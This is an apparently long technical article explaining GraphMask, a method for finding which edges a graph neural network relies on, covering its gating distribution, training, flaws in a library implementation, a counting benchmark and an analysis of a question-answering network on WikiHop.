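- A sparse relaxation samples gates from a continuous distribution that can also return exact zeros. Its gradients are unbiased and less noisy.

They chose the sparse relaxation and took their distribution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who had designed it to prune a network's own weights during training. It is called the hard concrete distribution. It starts from the same random values that PGExplainer uses, known as binary concrete samples, which come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them. It then stretches these values slightly past both ends of the interval and clips whatever falls outside:

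$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln \epsilon - \ln(1 - \epsilon) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1)$$

$$\bar s = s\,(r - l) + l, \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0, \bar s)\big)$$

The location $\gamma$ comes from the classifier, $\tau$ is the temperature, and the bounds satisfy $l < 0$ and $r > 1$. Louizos and colleagues used $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a constant temperature of 1/3 worked well. With these values and a location of 2, three random draws give:

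| Draw $\epsilon$ | $s$ | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.056 | −0.033 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.356 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| 0.50 | 0.998 | 1.097 | 1 |

The appendix of the GraphMask paper prints the stretch as $s(l - r) + r$, with $l$ and $r$ swapped, although it defines $l$ as the lower bound. Implementing that version would reverse the gate, so a location of 2 would leave it open with probability 0.23 instead of 0.94. Louizos and colleagues give the form used here, and *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) restates it.

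The probability that a gate is open has a simple formula. A gate is nonzero when $\bar s > 0$, which means $s > -l/(r - l)$. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the random draw:

$$\ln \epsilon - \ln(1 - \epsilon) > \tau \ln\frac{-l}{r} - \gamma$$

The left-hand side follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ is $\sigma(-t)$. This gives:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma - \tau \ln\frac{-l}{r}\right)$$

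With the values above, $\tau \ln(-l/r)$ is about −0.80, so the open probability is $\sigma(\gamma + 0.80)$. By the same reasoning, the probability that the gate is exactly 1 is $\sigma(\gamma - 0.80)$.

| Location | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | Nonzero in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.961 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.380 | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 0.769 | 0.943 |

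Training replaces the count of open gates with the sum of these probabilities. If all eight messages between words in the "Sequa" network had a location of 2, the sum would be about 7.5. Lowering any location lowers the sum smoothly, so gradient descent can minimize it.

Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that clipping blocks some gradients. When a sampled gate is clipped to 0 or 1, a small change in its location doesn't change its value, so that sample gives no gradient from the output. This happens for about 83% of samples at a location of 2 and about 97% at −4. The penalty still contributes a gradient every time, but only the remaining samples provide information about how the gate affects the output. They don't expect this to cause problems, since networks with ReLU units also have many zero gradients and train well.

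GraphMask uses the open probability as the edge's attribution score, rather than the gate's average value, because any nonzero gate can let information through. A score of 0.94 would mark an edge as retained, and 0.04 as superfluous. A score of 0.5 would be hard to interpret, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the scores in their experiments ended up close to 0 or 1.

### Why the penalty is not on gate size

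An L1 penalty, such as GNNExplainer's size penalty, adds up the gates' values instead of counting the open gates, so it has a gradient without these extra steps. But it falls as a gate's value shrinks, even if the gate never closes. Ten gates at 0.1 add 1 to an L1 penalty but 10 to an L0 penalty, which counts each of them as open.

An L1 penalty also weakens messages that the network needs, because it pulls their gates below 1 until lowering them further would harm the output more than it would reduce the penalty. Louizos and colleagues make the same point about weights: L1 produces zeros by shrinking all the weights, while L0 does not penalize the size of the nonzero ones. In GraphMask, a sampled gate of 0.3 adds as much to the penalty as a gate of 1, so the only way to lower the penalty is to make an exact zero more likely.

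### Training the gates

GraphMask starts training with most gates open, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues call essential for learning. It adds 2 to every location before sampling, so about 94% of gates are open when the classifier's initial outputs are near 0. Without this shift, 31% of messages would be blocked at random from the start, and another 38% would be scaled down. With it, the gated network begins close to the original, and training can then identify which messages the network can do without.

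GraphMask also adds the gates one layer at a time. It first trains gates for the last layer alone, then adds those for the layer below and trains both sets together, and continues down to the first layer. This may help because blocking a message in a low layer changes the inputs of every layer above it, so the upper gates are easier to train while the lower layers are intact. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the schedule helped but offer no theoretical argument for it. They chose the number of training iterations between additions based on how sparse the result was on development data, using one iteration for semantic role labelling and three for question answering.

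They also found that the multiplier $\lambda$ needed its own optimiser. They trained the classifier and baselines with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, and $\lambda$ with RMSProp at 0.01. Adam and RMSProp are standard variants of gradient descent that adapt their step sizes.

Each training step takes at most twice as long as an equivalent step on the network under study, because GraphMask runs that network once to compute the gates and then trains through the gated version. Training time therefore grows with the network's own running time, whereas the time needed for exhaustive erasure search doubles with every added edge. All the experiments ran on a single Titan X graphics card.

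Some GNNs need a different classifier because they never compute individual messages. They update all nodes at once by multiplying a matrix of node vectors by an adjacency matrix, which records the edges of each relation type. The usual classifier would need an input for every possible pair of nodes, connected or not, which means 250,000 inputs to the hidden layer for a graph of 500 nodes.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' faster version applies the hidden layer once per node, 500 times in this example. It then multiplies the result by a matrix specific to the relation type and takes the dot product with the other node's vector to get each location. This classifier takes the two nodes and the relation type as input, but not the message. The gate then divides each entry of the adjacency matrix between the message and the baseline. The entries keep their original values, so any normalisation by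 node degree is unchanged. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used this form for the question-answering network and the edge-by-edge form for semantic role labelling.

### Amortisation and the ban on look-ahead

GraphMask guards against hindsight bias in two ways. First, it uses amortisation, as PGExplainer does, so the same classifier weights serve all examples. GraphMask applies these weights to examples it was not trained on. Second, when the classifier sets the gate for a message at layer $k$, it uses only the information the network had when computing that message.

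Suppose again that the "Sequa" network predicts only whether the final value is above 10. For simplicity, suppose also that blocked messages become zero. If "engines" starts at 4, the final value is 15. Blocking the first-layer message from "Sequa" to "makes" lowers it to 13, so the prediction stays the same. A search on this sentence alone would therefore discard the message.

Suppose "engines" starts at 2 in another sentence. The final value is 11, and blocking the same message lowers it to 9, which changes the prediction. The classifier receives the same inputs in both sentences ("Sequa" at 1, "makes" at 2 and a message of 2), so it must give both messages the same location. If it closes the gate, the prediction for the second sentence changes, and the divergence penalty pushes the gate open again.

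The classifier also can't choose arbitrarily between interchangeable edges. If a node takes the maximum of two equal messages from neighbours with equal vectors, a search on that example can drop either one. GraphMask's classifier gives both edges the same location, so it tends to keep both if the prediction depends on that value. It then retains more edges than are needed to reproduce the output, but the retained set is closer to the information the network had available.

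Schlichtkrull and colleagues also built a non-amortised version to test how much these choices matter. It drops the classifier and optimises a separate location parameter for each gate on the example being explained. On a counting task with a known answer, this version missed most of the relevant edges, while the amortised version found all of them.

The ban on look-ahead is weaker in the upper layers, where each node's vector already contains information from its neighbours. The classifier for the last layer receives vectors that are only one step from the output, so it may be able to predict the output fairly well. It still has less information than PGExplainer's predictor, which uses the final vectors. Schlichtkrull and colleagues make a similar criticism of Schulz and colleagues' information-bottleneck method for image networks, which also trains a second network to predict relevance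 but gives it access to layers above the one it is scoring.

Amortisation can introduce errors. A classifier that can't distinguish useful messages from useless ones may keep both. It may also drop a message that matters in only a few examples, since the tolerance applies to the average across examples.

After training, explaining a new example requires only two runs of the network, one to compute the gates and one to check the result.

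### The version in PyTorch Geometric

In the code that Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov published, one script trains the GNN, and a separate script then trains and validates GraphMask on it. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for building GNNs, has its own implementation, GraphMaskExplainer, which does not follow this design.

According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, each request for an explanation creates a new set of gate classifiers and trains them on the input being explained. Training takes 100 epochs per layer by default. A two-layer network therefore needs 200 epochs, each of which runs the network twice, for a total of 400 runs per explanation. The file stores the value of the class's "allow_multiple_explanations" option but never uses it.

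This removes amortisation across examples, and with it much of the protection against hindsight bias. Some sharing remains, because the same classifier processes all edges of the input graph at each layer. The library's version therefore lies between GraphMask and the non-amortised variant, in which every gate has its own free parameter. The sharing provides more protection if the user explains all nodes of a large graph together, because the classifier then has to work for many predictions at once.

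The multiplier doesn't work as published either. The code resets it to 0.55 in every epoch, so updates don't carry over to the next. The weight on exceeding the tolerance therefore stays at about 1, however long the violation lasts. The penalty for open gates has a default weight of 5, so closing all the gates in a layer can lower the penalty by almost 5. With a cross-entropy loss, guessing between two classes at random exceeds the tolerance of 0.03 by only about 0.66. The default settings can thus favour closing gates even when doing so ruins the prediction.

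The gated run differs from the original network even when every gate is open. The code normalises each message and sets its negative entries to zero before applying the gate. It also multiplies the node features by a mask whose values start near 0.5. So a difference in output can come from these changes rather than from a blocked edge.

The code rounds each gate to 0 or 1 by comparing it with the midpoint between the lowest and highest gate in the layer. If all the gates in a layer equal 1, the midpoint is also 1. None of them exceeds it, so the code sets them all to 0 and marks every edge in that layer as unimportant.

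Finally, the code averages the gates over the layers and returns one number per edge. Suppose it had correctly found the four messages that affect the exact value of "Sequa". The edge from "makes" to "Sequa" would score 1, because both of its messages matter. The edge from "engines" to "makes" would score 0.5, but that score would not show whether its message mattered in the first layer or the second.

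Debian's package of release 2.7.0 of the library still includes the class. A benchmark that uses it under the name GraphMask tests a method that has no classifier shared across examples, no adaptive multiplier and no separate results for each layer.

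## A counting task where the right edges are known

On a real model, nobody knows in advance which edges GraphMask should keep, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues first tested it on an artificial task where they could work out the right edges. Each example is a star graph in which 6 to 12 outer nodes each send one coloured edge to a central node. A query names two colours, and the network has to decide whether more edges have the first colour than the second.

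They generated the graphs at random and trained a network with one message-passing layer, which classified every example correctly. They argued that the network had to count all the edges of the two queried colours to do this. Their gold standard, the set of edges that a faithful explanation should retain, is therefore all the edges of those two colours and no others.

### One graph worked by hand

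All nodes start with the same vector, which encodes the two colours in the query. The message on an edge depends only on that vector and the edge's colour, so two green edges in the same graph carry identical messages. The central node adds up the messages, and a small readout network turns the sum into a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose a graph has three green edges, two orange, two purple and two grey, and the query is whether green is more frequent than orange. A simple network could solve this by sending (1, 0) along green edges, (0, 1) along orange edges and (0, 0) along the rest. The messages sum to (3, 2), and the readout outputs yes because the first number is larger. The trained network's messages have 50 entries and need not be this simple, but they must also let the readout compare the two counts.

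Removing the purple and grey edges leaves the sum at (3, 2). If the only requirement is that the answer stays "yes", a search can also remove both orange edges and two of the green ones, which leaves (1, 0). If the query is instead whether orange is more frequent than green, the full sum is (2, 3) and the answer is no. Removing every edge gives (0, 0), and the answer is still no because the first number isn't larger.

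Choosing one green edge for the first query and no edges for the second is hindsight bias, because a search can only do this if it already has the answers. The network added up all three green edges. When it computed its messages, its vectors contained only the query, so they could not indicate that two of those edges would turn out to be unnecessary.

The single green edge also reveals very little about the network. A network that only checked whether the graph had any green edge would get the same explanation here, although it would also answer yes for a graph with one green edge and five orange ones.

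Hindsight bias also occurs on real tasks. De Cao and colleagues ran an exact erasure search on a question-answering model asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The search kept almost only the answer and discarded the question. The model can predict the answer from the answer alone, but that doesn't mean it didn't use anything else when it had the whole passage.

### How six methods scored

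Schlichtkrull and colleagues scored each method by precision, the share of retained edges that belong to the gold standard, and recall, the share of gold-standard edges that the method retained. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the example, keeping only one green edge gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%. Keeping all nine edges would give an F1 of 71% even though it would explain nothing, so F1 penalizes very small explanations heavily.

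| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask without amortisation | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask with amortisation | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer, the information bottleneck and integrated gradients produce graded scores, so they need a threshold to determine which edges count as retained. For each method, Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and used the one with the best F1 on validation data. This helps the baselines because it tunes them against the gold standard, which would not be available on a real task.

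Erasure search, GNNExplainer and non-amortised GraphMask each fit their explanation to one example at a time. Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected the scores and found that all three had reached the minimal solution from the worked example, keeping one edge of the first colour for a "yes" and none for a "no". Nearly all the edges they kept were relevant, which explains their high precision, but they missed most of the edges the network had counted. A better optimiser would not help, because the minimal solution is the one that best satisfies their objectives.

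The non-amortised version of GraphMask is the most useful comparison because it has the same penalty, tolerance and kind of gate as the full method. Its slightly higher recall may just mean that gradient training often stopped before reaching the smallest set of edges. De Cao and colleagues found something similar with DiffMask, a related method that masks words instead of edges. They compared masks from a non-amortised version of DiffMask with those from exact erasure search on a sentiment classifier. The two agreed fairly well, with an F1 of 81%, but DiffMask reached an optimal solution for only 33% of sentences.

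Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) designed the **information bottleneck** method for image networks in *Restricting the Flow*. It replaces part of a signal with random noise and penalises the information that still gets through. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted it by giving each message one soft gate, which a shared network predicts from the same vectors that GraphMask uses. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of all the messages in the training data.

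They report that every edge received some attribution, but don't say why. One likely reason is that the noise interferes with counting. Suppose there are four equally common colours and the network sends the simple messages described above. Replacing the purple and grey messages in the example with noise would add an error with a standard deviation of about 1.2 to the difference between the two counts. Green leads by only 1, so the answer would flip about one time in five. Keeping the useless edges partly open would reduce this error. GraphMask's constant baseline adds no noise, so this reason for keeping useless edges partly open doesn't apply to it.

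**Integrated gradients.** This method multiplies each message by a number $z_e$, raises all these numbers together from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way:

$$a_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_e}\bigg|_{\text{all } z = \alpha} d\alpha$$

It doesn't search for a small set of edges, so nothing in it favours one green edge over another. It found 93.5% of the needed edges without amortisation. Fitting an explanation to one example therefore causes hindsight bias only when the method also searches for the smallest explanation.

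The trouble with integrated gradients is the threshold. Suppose the readout gives "yes" a probability of $\sigma(10d)$, where $d$ is the first colour's lead. Each edge of the first colour then gets this score, and each edge of the second colour gets its negative:

$$a = \frac{\sigma(10d) - 0.5}{d}$$

The score is about 0.5 with a lead of 1 and about 0.1 with a lead of 5, because the same change in the output is spread over a larger lead. A threshold of 0.3 would retain every needed edge in the first graph and none in the second. A threshold of 0.05 would retain every needed edge in both graphs, but it would also retain some irrelevant edges, since these received some attribution in the trained network.

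Schlichtkrull and colleagues normalised the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and took absolute values before applying the threshold. They found that scores still varied greatly between graphs with different numbers of edges, so no single threshold could always separate useful edges from superfluous ones.

**GraphMask with amortisation.** In this network, the gate classifier's inputs contain only the query and the edge's colour, so all green edges in a graph get the same score. The classifier also can't drop all edges of a queried colour. Without the orange edges, for example, the network would answer yes to "more green than orange?" for any graph with a green edge, which would exceed the tolerance. Recall is therefore 100%. Precision is 98.8% because the classifier kept a few irrelevant edges.

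This is an easy test for GraphMask because, with only one layer, the classifier has no access to the counts and can't work out the answer in advance. The star graphs don't test how well the method avoids hindsight bias in the upper layers of a deeper network, where the restriction on look-ahead is weaker.

An explainer shared across examples can still give misleading explanations. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a feature selector is trained jointly with the model that predicts from the selected features, the selection can encode the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with red and blue nodes to count, plus one green and one violet node in every graph. A network that selects its own explanation can achieve the best possible loss by selecting the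 green node for one answer and the violet node for the other. GraphMask avoids this on the star graphs because the network under study is frozen and the classifier doesn't have the answer to encode.

### Does the network really use every edge of both colours?

The gold standard depends on a claim about what the network must compute, and there is a good argument for it. Edges of the same colour carry identical messages, and the central node adds them all, so the network cannot treat one green edge differently from another. An explanation that keeps one green edge and drops two others therefore separates edges that the network treats the same.

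However, the argument is weaker after the sum. No graph has more than 12 edges, so a graph with seven green edges must have more green than orange. The readout could learn to answer yes whenever the green count reaches seven, regardless of the orange count. Such a network would still classify every example correctly, but in a graph with seven green edges and three orange ones, the orange edges would have no effect on the answer. The gold standard would still require them, so it has the same weakness as the planted motifs.

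De Cao and colleagues checked the equivalent claim for DiffMask by looking inside the model. Their task was to decide whether a sequence has more of one digit than another, for example more 8s than 1s. The model first combines each digit with the query and then reads through the sequence. They limited the intermediate vectors to two entries so they could plot them, and found that a straight line separated the queried digits from the others. The first layer therefore filters the digits and leaves the counting to the second. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, although it doesn't rule out a shortcut in the counting.

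They then measured how far each method's scores were from an even split over the queried digits, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. DiffMask scored 0.00, the information bottleneck 0.18, and exact erasure search and integrated gradients both 0.27. So integrated gradients did no better than erasure search on this task, even though it came second on the star graphs. The two experiments use different models and measures, but the good result on star graphs doesn't carry over to every counting task.

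The star graphs avoid some known problems with artificial tests. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises a list of these problems by Faber and colleagues. One is that a poorly trained network may not have learned the intended pattern, so that the network's failure looks like a failure of the explainer. The network's perfect accuracy makes that unlikely here. Another is that bias terms can make the planted pattern unnecessary, for example if the network outputs "no" unless it finds evidence for "yes". An empty star graph does produce a "no", but in other "no" graphs the network has to use the edges to establish that the first colour isn't ahead.

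### When one edge is a good answer

Erasure search did find a smallest set of edges that reproduces the answer. One green edge is enough to get a "yes" from the network, but it doesn't show which edges the network used. Similarly, Schulz and colleagues guarantee that regions their method scores as zero are not necessary for the prediction, but add that the network might still use information from those regions when there is no noise.

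Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, separate several of these questions formally. They call a smallest subgraph that reproduces the label a trivial explanation. A prime implicant explanation has to meet a stricter condition: the label must stay the same whichever other parts of the original graph one adds back, and no smaller part of the explanation may have this property. For the nine-edge example, the definitions give:

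| | More green than orange? (yes) | More orange than green? (no) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial explanation | one green edge | no edges |
| Prime implicant explanation | all three green edges | any two green edges |
| Gold standard | three green and two orange | three green and two orange |

A single green edge does not meet the stricter condition, because adding back the two orange edges changes the answer to no. With all three green edges in place, the orange edges can't change the answer. For the reversed query, two green edges are enough, because the graph has only two orange edges and a tie counts as a no. Neither prime implicant explanation contains an orange edge, so even an explanation that guarantees the answer can omit one of the two colors being compared.

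On other tasks, the smallest set is a much better answer. If the question is whether a graph contains a green edge, one green edge proves that it does, and adding to the graph can't change that. Azzolin and colleagues show that trivial explanations are also prime implicant explanations for any "yes" that depends only on the presence of some pattern. Many tests of GNN explainers use such patterns, including the planted houses that Ying and colleagues used to test GNNExplainer. Counting is different, so GNNExplainer's low score on the star graphs doesn't show that it is equally bad at finding patterns. Azzolin and colleagues' proofs concern networks that select their own explanations, but they expect the results to apply to many post-hoc methods too, because these also look for minimal subgraphs.

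Even the full gold standard of three green and two orange edges doesn't show that the network compares two counts. A network that checked whether the total number of green and orange edges was odd would need the same five edges. Azzolin and colleagues found this problem in a task where the goal was to predict whether a graph had more red or blue nodes. A simple linear model recovered the rule, but subgraph explanations didn't convey it.

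### What one layer can't test

The network has one layer and the star graphs have no paths longer than a single edge, so the task can't test whether GraphMask finds the right layers or paths. It also doesn't test the learned baseline much, because the number of edges varies from graph to graph. A network that classifies every graph correctly must already handle missing messages, so replacing messages with zeros does little harm.

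Integrated gradients also benefits from the single layer. In a deeper network, information from a distant node passes through several messages, all of which are only partly present while the multipliers rise from 0 to 1. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that this makes the method systematically underestimate the importance of long paths, so its F1 of 90.8 probably overstates how well it would do on a network with several layers.

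## Co-reference and other links in a question-answering model

Schlichtkrull and colleagues next analysed a question-answering network. It has three layers, so GraphMask can show at which layer an edge matters and which edges form paths. There is no gold standard to check the result against, as there was for the star graphs.

*Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018) introduced this network as Entity-GCN. They built it for WikiHop, a dataset of questions that a reader can answer by combining several documents, although sometimes a single sentence is enough. Each question names an entity and a relation, and the network must pick the missing entity from a list of candidates. On average, a question comes with about 20 candidates and 14 short documents, some of which are irrelevant.

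### One question as a graph

One WikiHop question asks which country Thorildsplan is in. One document describes Thorildsplan as a small park in Stockholm, and another describes Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. The candidates include Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Italy.

Entity-GCN creates a node for every mention of the query entity or a candidate. It finds mentions by exact string matching, then adds others, such as pronouns, from an automatic co-reference system. Four types of edge connect the mentions. To illustrate them, suppose a third document reads, "Sweden borders Finland. The country has ten million people."

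| Edge type | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match | mentions with the same wording | "Sweden" in document 2 and "Sweden" in document 3 |
| Same-document | mentions in one document | "Sweden" and "Finland" in document 3 |
| Co-reference | mentions that the system assigns to the same entity | "Sweden" and "The country" in document 3 |
| Complement | mentions with none of these links | "Thorildsplan" and "Sweden" in document 2 |

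These five mentions form ten pairs, six of which have only a complement edge. A pair can have two types of edge, as "Sweden" and "The country" do.

"Thorildsplan" has only complement edges. A human reader would connect the two real documents through "Stockholm". But Stockholm gets a node only if it is a candidate, and the candidates De Cao and colleagues list are all countries. Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2022), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Multihop Reasoning*, rebuilt the network and added nodes for intermediate entities such as Stockholm. Accuracy rose from 65.77% to 67.77%.

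Complement edges connect every pair of mentions that no other edge connects, so the graph carries information only through its edge types. De Cao and colleagues trained a version with a single edge type, which answered 62.7% of validation questions correctly, barely more than the 62.4% of a version with no edges between mentions. The full network reached 65.1%.

Each layer computes an update for every mention and mixes it with the mention's old vector:

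$$p_k(v) = f_s\big(x_{k-1}(v)\big) + \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)}\;\sum_{r \in R(u,v)} f_r\big(x_{k-1}(u)\big)$$

$$x_k(v) = a_k(v) \odot \tanh\big(p_k(v)\big) + \big(1 - a_k(v)\big) \odot x_{k-1}(v)$$

The function $f_s$ transforms the mention's own vector, and $f_r$ transforms a neighbour's vector according to the edge type $r$. The set $R(u,v)$ contains the edge types between mentions $u$ and $v$. The vector $a_k(v)$ contains sigmoid gates that control how much of the update replaces the old vector. These gates are part of Entity-GCN and act on whole updates, unlike GraphMask's gates, which act on single messages.

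Dividing by the number of neighbours makes each message small. Graphs in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' version had about 59 mentions on average. In a graph of that size, each mention receives messages from 58 neighbours, each weighted by 1/58. With one edge in each direction between every pair of mentions, the graph has 3,422 messages per layer and more than 10,000 over three layers.

All three layers share weights, so if complement edges matter in the first layer but not the second, it must be because the mentions' vectors have changed. After the third layer, the network scores every mention against the query, and each candidate gets the highest score among its mentions.

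The best version of Entity-GCN starts from ELMo vectors, which reflect the sentence around each mention. Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed a weaker version that starts from GloVe vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. This version's input contains only the query, the names and the edge types, so it leaves out the text saying that Stockholm "is the capital of" Sweden. De Cao and colleagues found that removing the graph layers and retraining lowered this version's accuracy from 59.2% to 51.2%, a much larger drop than for the ELMo version. The GraphMask results therefore describe a network that relies unusually heavily on the graph.

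### Keeping 27% of the edges

GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. At that rate, a graph with 59 mentions would keep about 2,800 messages, too many to read one by one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues show one example, a question about the record label of "Phi", but mostly report statistics over many questions.

A pruned network with accuracy similar to the original's may still give different answers. The original network is wrong on 41% of questions, and pruning could replace one wrong answer with another without affecting accuracy. It could also correct some answers while making others wrong.

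Schlichtkrull and colleagues then removed some of the retained edges at random:

| Retained edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 58.6% |
| 75% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 25% | 47.7% |
| 0% | 45.2% |

The network clearly depends on the retained edges as a group. But removing a quarter of them lowers the score by 3.4 points, which could mean that every edge matters a little or that a few matter a lot. Comparing GraphMask's selection with a random 27% of all edges would also test whether that selection is better than chance.

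With all its edges removed, this network does worse than the version trained without graph layers, which scores 51.2%. Retraining lets a network compensate for what is missing, as in Li and colleagues' experiment on word vectors. In this case, the retrained network makes better use of the names and the query.

To see whether the selection depended on chance, Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five random seeds. Agreement between the runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If every run keeps 27% of the messages, this means that two runs agree on about 86% of them, compared with about 61% by chance. Most of that agreement is on blocked messages, and a second run would block about a quarter of the messages that the first keeps. Claims about a whole edge type are therefore safer than claims about a single edge.

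### Edge types at each layer

Schlichtkrull and colleagues give this breakdown of the retained edges:

| Edge type | Share of edges in the data | Retained in layer 1 | Retained in layer 2 | Retained in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 8.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Same-document | 13.2% | 5.9% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Co-reference | 4.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Complement | 73.5% | 31.9% | 0% | 0% |
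| All types | 100% | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |

The last three columns are shares of all retained edges across the three layers. The 31.9% means that nearly a third of all retained edges are complement edges in the first layer, not that GraphMask kept 31.9% of the complement edges there. The share of each edge type that GraphMask kept in a layer can't be calculated from the overall 27%. For same-document edges in the second layer, the calculation gives more than 100%, perhaps because the percentages are averages over graphs of different sizes.

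Complement edges make up most of what GraphMask retains in the first layer and none of what it retains in later layers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the network uses them for an initial pooling of context. In the Thorildsplan graph, only complement edges can bring "Sweden" in document 2 information about "Thorildsplan" or "Finland" in the first layer. After that layer, each mention has received an average over the others, so a second round may add little. This would explain why a constant can replace the later complement messages, though Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't test this explanation.

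De Cao and colleagues had concluded that co-reference edges play a marginal role. When they retrained the ELMo version without these edges, validation accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 64.8%, and test accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.6%. Staliūnaitė and colleagues left the co-reference system out of their version because it had little impact, and still roughly matched the original accuracy.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues partly disagree with that conclusion, because GraphMask retained some co-reference edges in the first layer. Only 2.3% of these overlapped with a match edge, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset. They conclude that the network relies on co-reference only in harder cases that string matching misses. An example would be the edge between "Sweden" and "The country".

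Both findings can be true, because the trained GloVe network may use co-reference edges that a retrained ELMo network can do without. Blocking only the GloVe network's co-reference messages and measuring how many answers change would test this more directly. The table can't show how many would change, because 4.4% of the retained edges could account for a large or a small part of the network's accuracy.

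The overlap may also be low because GraphMask blocks redundant messages. For example, two mentions of "Sweden" in a document may have both a match edge and a co-reference edge. Both messages come from the same source vector, and the network adds them together. If one message is enough to keep the output within the tolerance, the L0 penalty favors blocking the other. GraphMask's classifier could learn to do this for all such pairs, because identical names start with identical GloVe vectors. The original network may still have used both messages, so the low overlap shows that co-reference edges can be removed when there is also a match edge, but doesn't show that the network ignored them.

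### Paths from the query to the candidates

GraphMask retained at least one edge between a mention of the query entity and the rest of the graph in 92.7% of examples, even though every mention's starting vector already includes the query. In 84.1% of examples, it retained such an edge in the first layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues hypothesise that the network uses the graph to identify which mentions share a name or a document with the query entity and, when they share neither, how else they connect to it.

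The share of retained edges that lie on paths starting at a mention of the query entity rises from 11.8% in the first layer to 42.7% in the second and 73.8% in the third. In the Thorildsplan graph, one such path runs along a complement edge from "Thorildsplan" to "Sweden" in document 2, then along a match edge to "Sweden" in document 3, and then along a same-document edge to "Finland".

Much of this rise would happen with any set of edges. In the first layer, an edge counts only if it starts at a mention of the query entity. In the second, it can start at any mention reached in the first layer. Suppose 2 of 59 mentions refer to the query entity and we keep 27% of the edges in each layer at random. The expected shares are then about 3%, 48% and nearly 100%. The reported rise is therefore weak evidence that the network directs information away from the query entity, and the measurement needs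 a random baseline like this one.

The most common paths begin with a complement edge, which is followed by one match or same-document edge in 22% of paths and by two such edges in 52%. Match and same-document edges in the first layer tend to form one-edge paths rather than start longer ones. So the typical path first brings in information from an unrelated mention and then spreads it between mentions that share a name or a document.

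A retained path connects the query to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, so the retained paths do not single out the predicted answer or the correct one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network also carries evidence to the alternatives. In the Thorildsplan example, information would reach Finland and Denmark almost as often as Sweden.

GraphMask's objective encourages this result. The network turns its scores into probabilities over all the candidates, so a change in Finland's score also changes Sweden's probability. The divergence penalty compares the whole distribution before and after pruning, so removing evidence about wrong candidates can increase the penalty too. The classifier also can't keep only the edges that lead to the winner, because the winner can't yet be determined in the lower layers. The retained edges therefore shouldn't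 be read as a chain of reasoning that leads only to Sweden.

GraphMask also retained the reverse of 49% of the retained edges in the first layer, 98% in the second and 79% in the third. In the "Phi" example, same-document edges run both ways between "Japan" and "Johnny & Associates". Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer that the exchange of information between mentions is crucial. But if the classifier simply keeps almost all match and same-document edges in the second layer, it will keep almost all their reverses too. Blocking one direction of each pair and checking whether accuracy falls would be a better test.

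### Which layer matters most?

GNNExplainer and integrated gradients give very different results for this network. Schlichtkrull and colleagues calculated each layer's share of each method's total score. This required a separate GNNExplainer score for each layer, which the original method doesn't provide. They then dropped all the edges in one layer at a time and measured accuracy, which was 59.0% with every layer intact.

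| Layer | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | GraphMask | Accuracy without the layer's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 11.3% | 51.6% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 33.0% | 28.8% | 41.6% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 55.7% | 19.6% | 52.0% |

Dropping the first layer does the most damage, and dropping the third does the least. Only GraphMask ranks the layers in that order, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues take as a sign that the other two methods are unlikely to be faithful.

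However, the test may not measure what it is supposed to. Dropping the first layer's edges leaves an accuracy of 33.1%, while removing every retained edge from all three layers leaves 45.2%. If both experiments removed edges the same way, it would be strange for removing more of them to do less damage.

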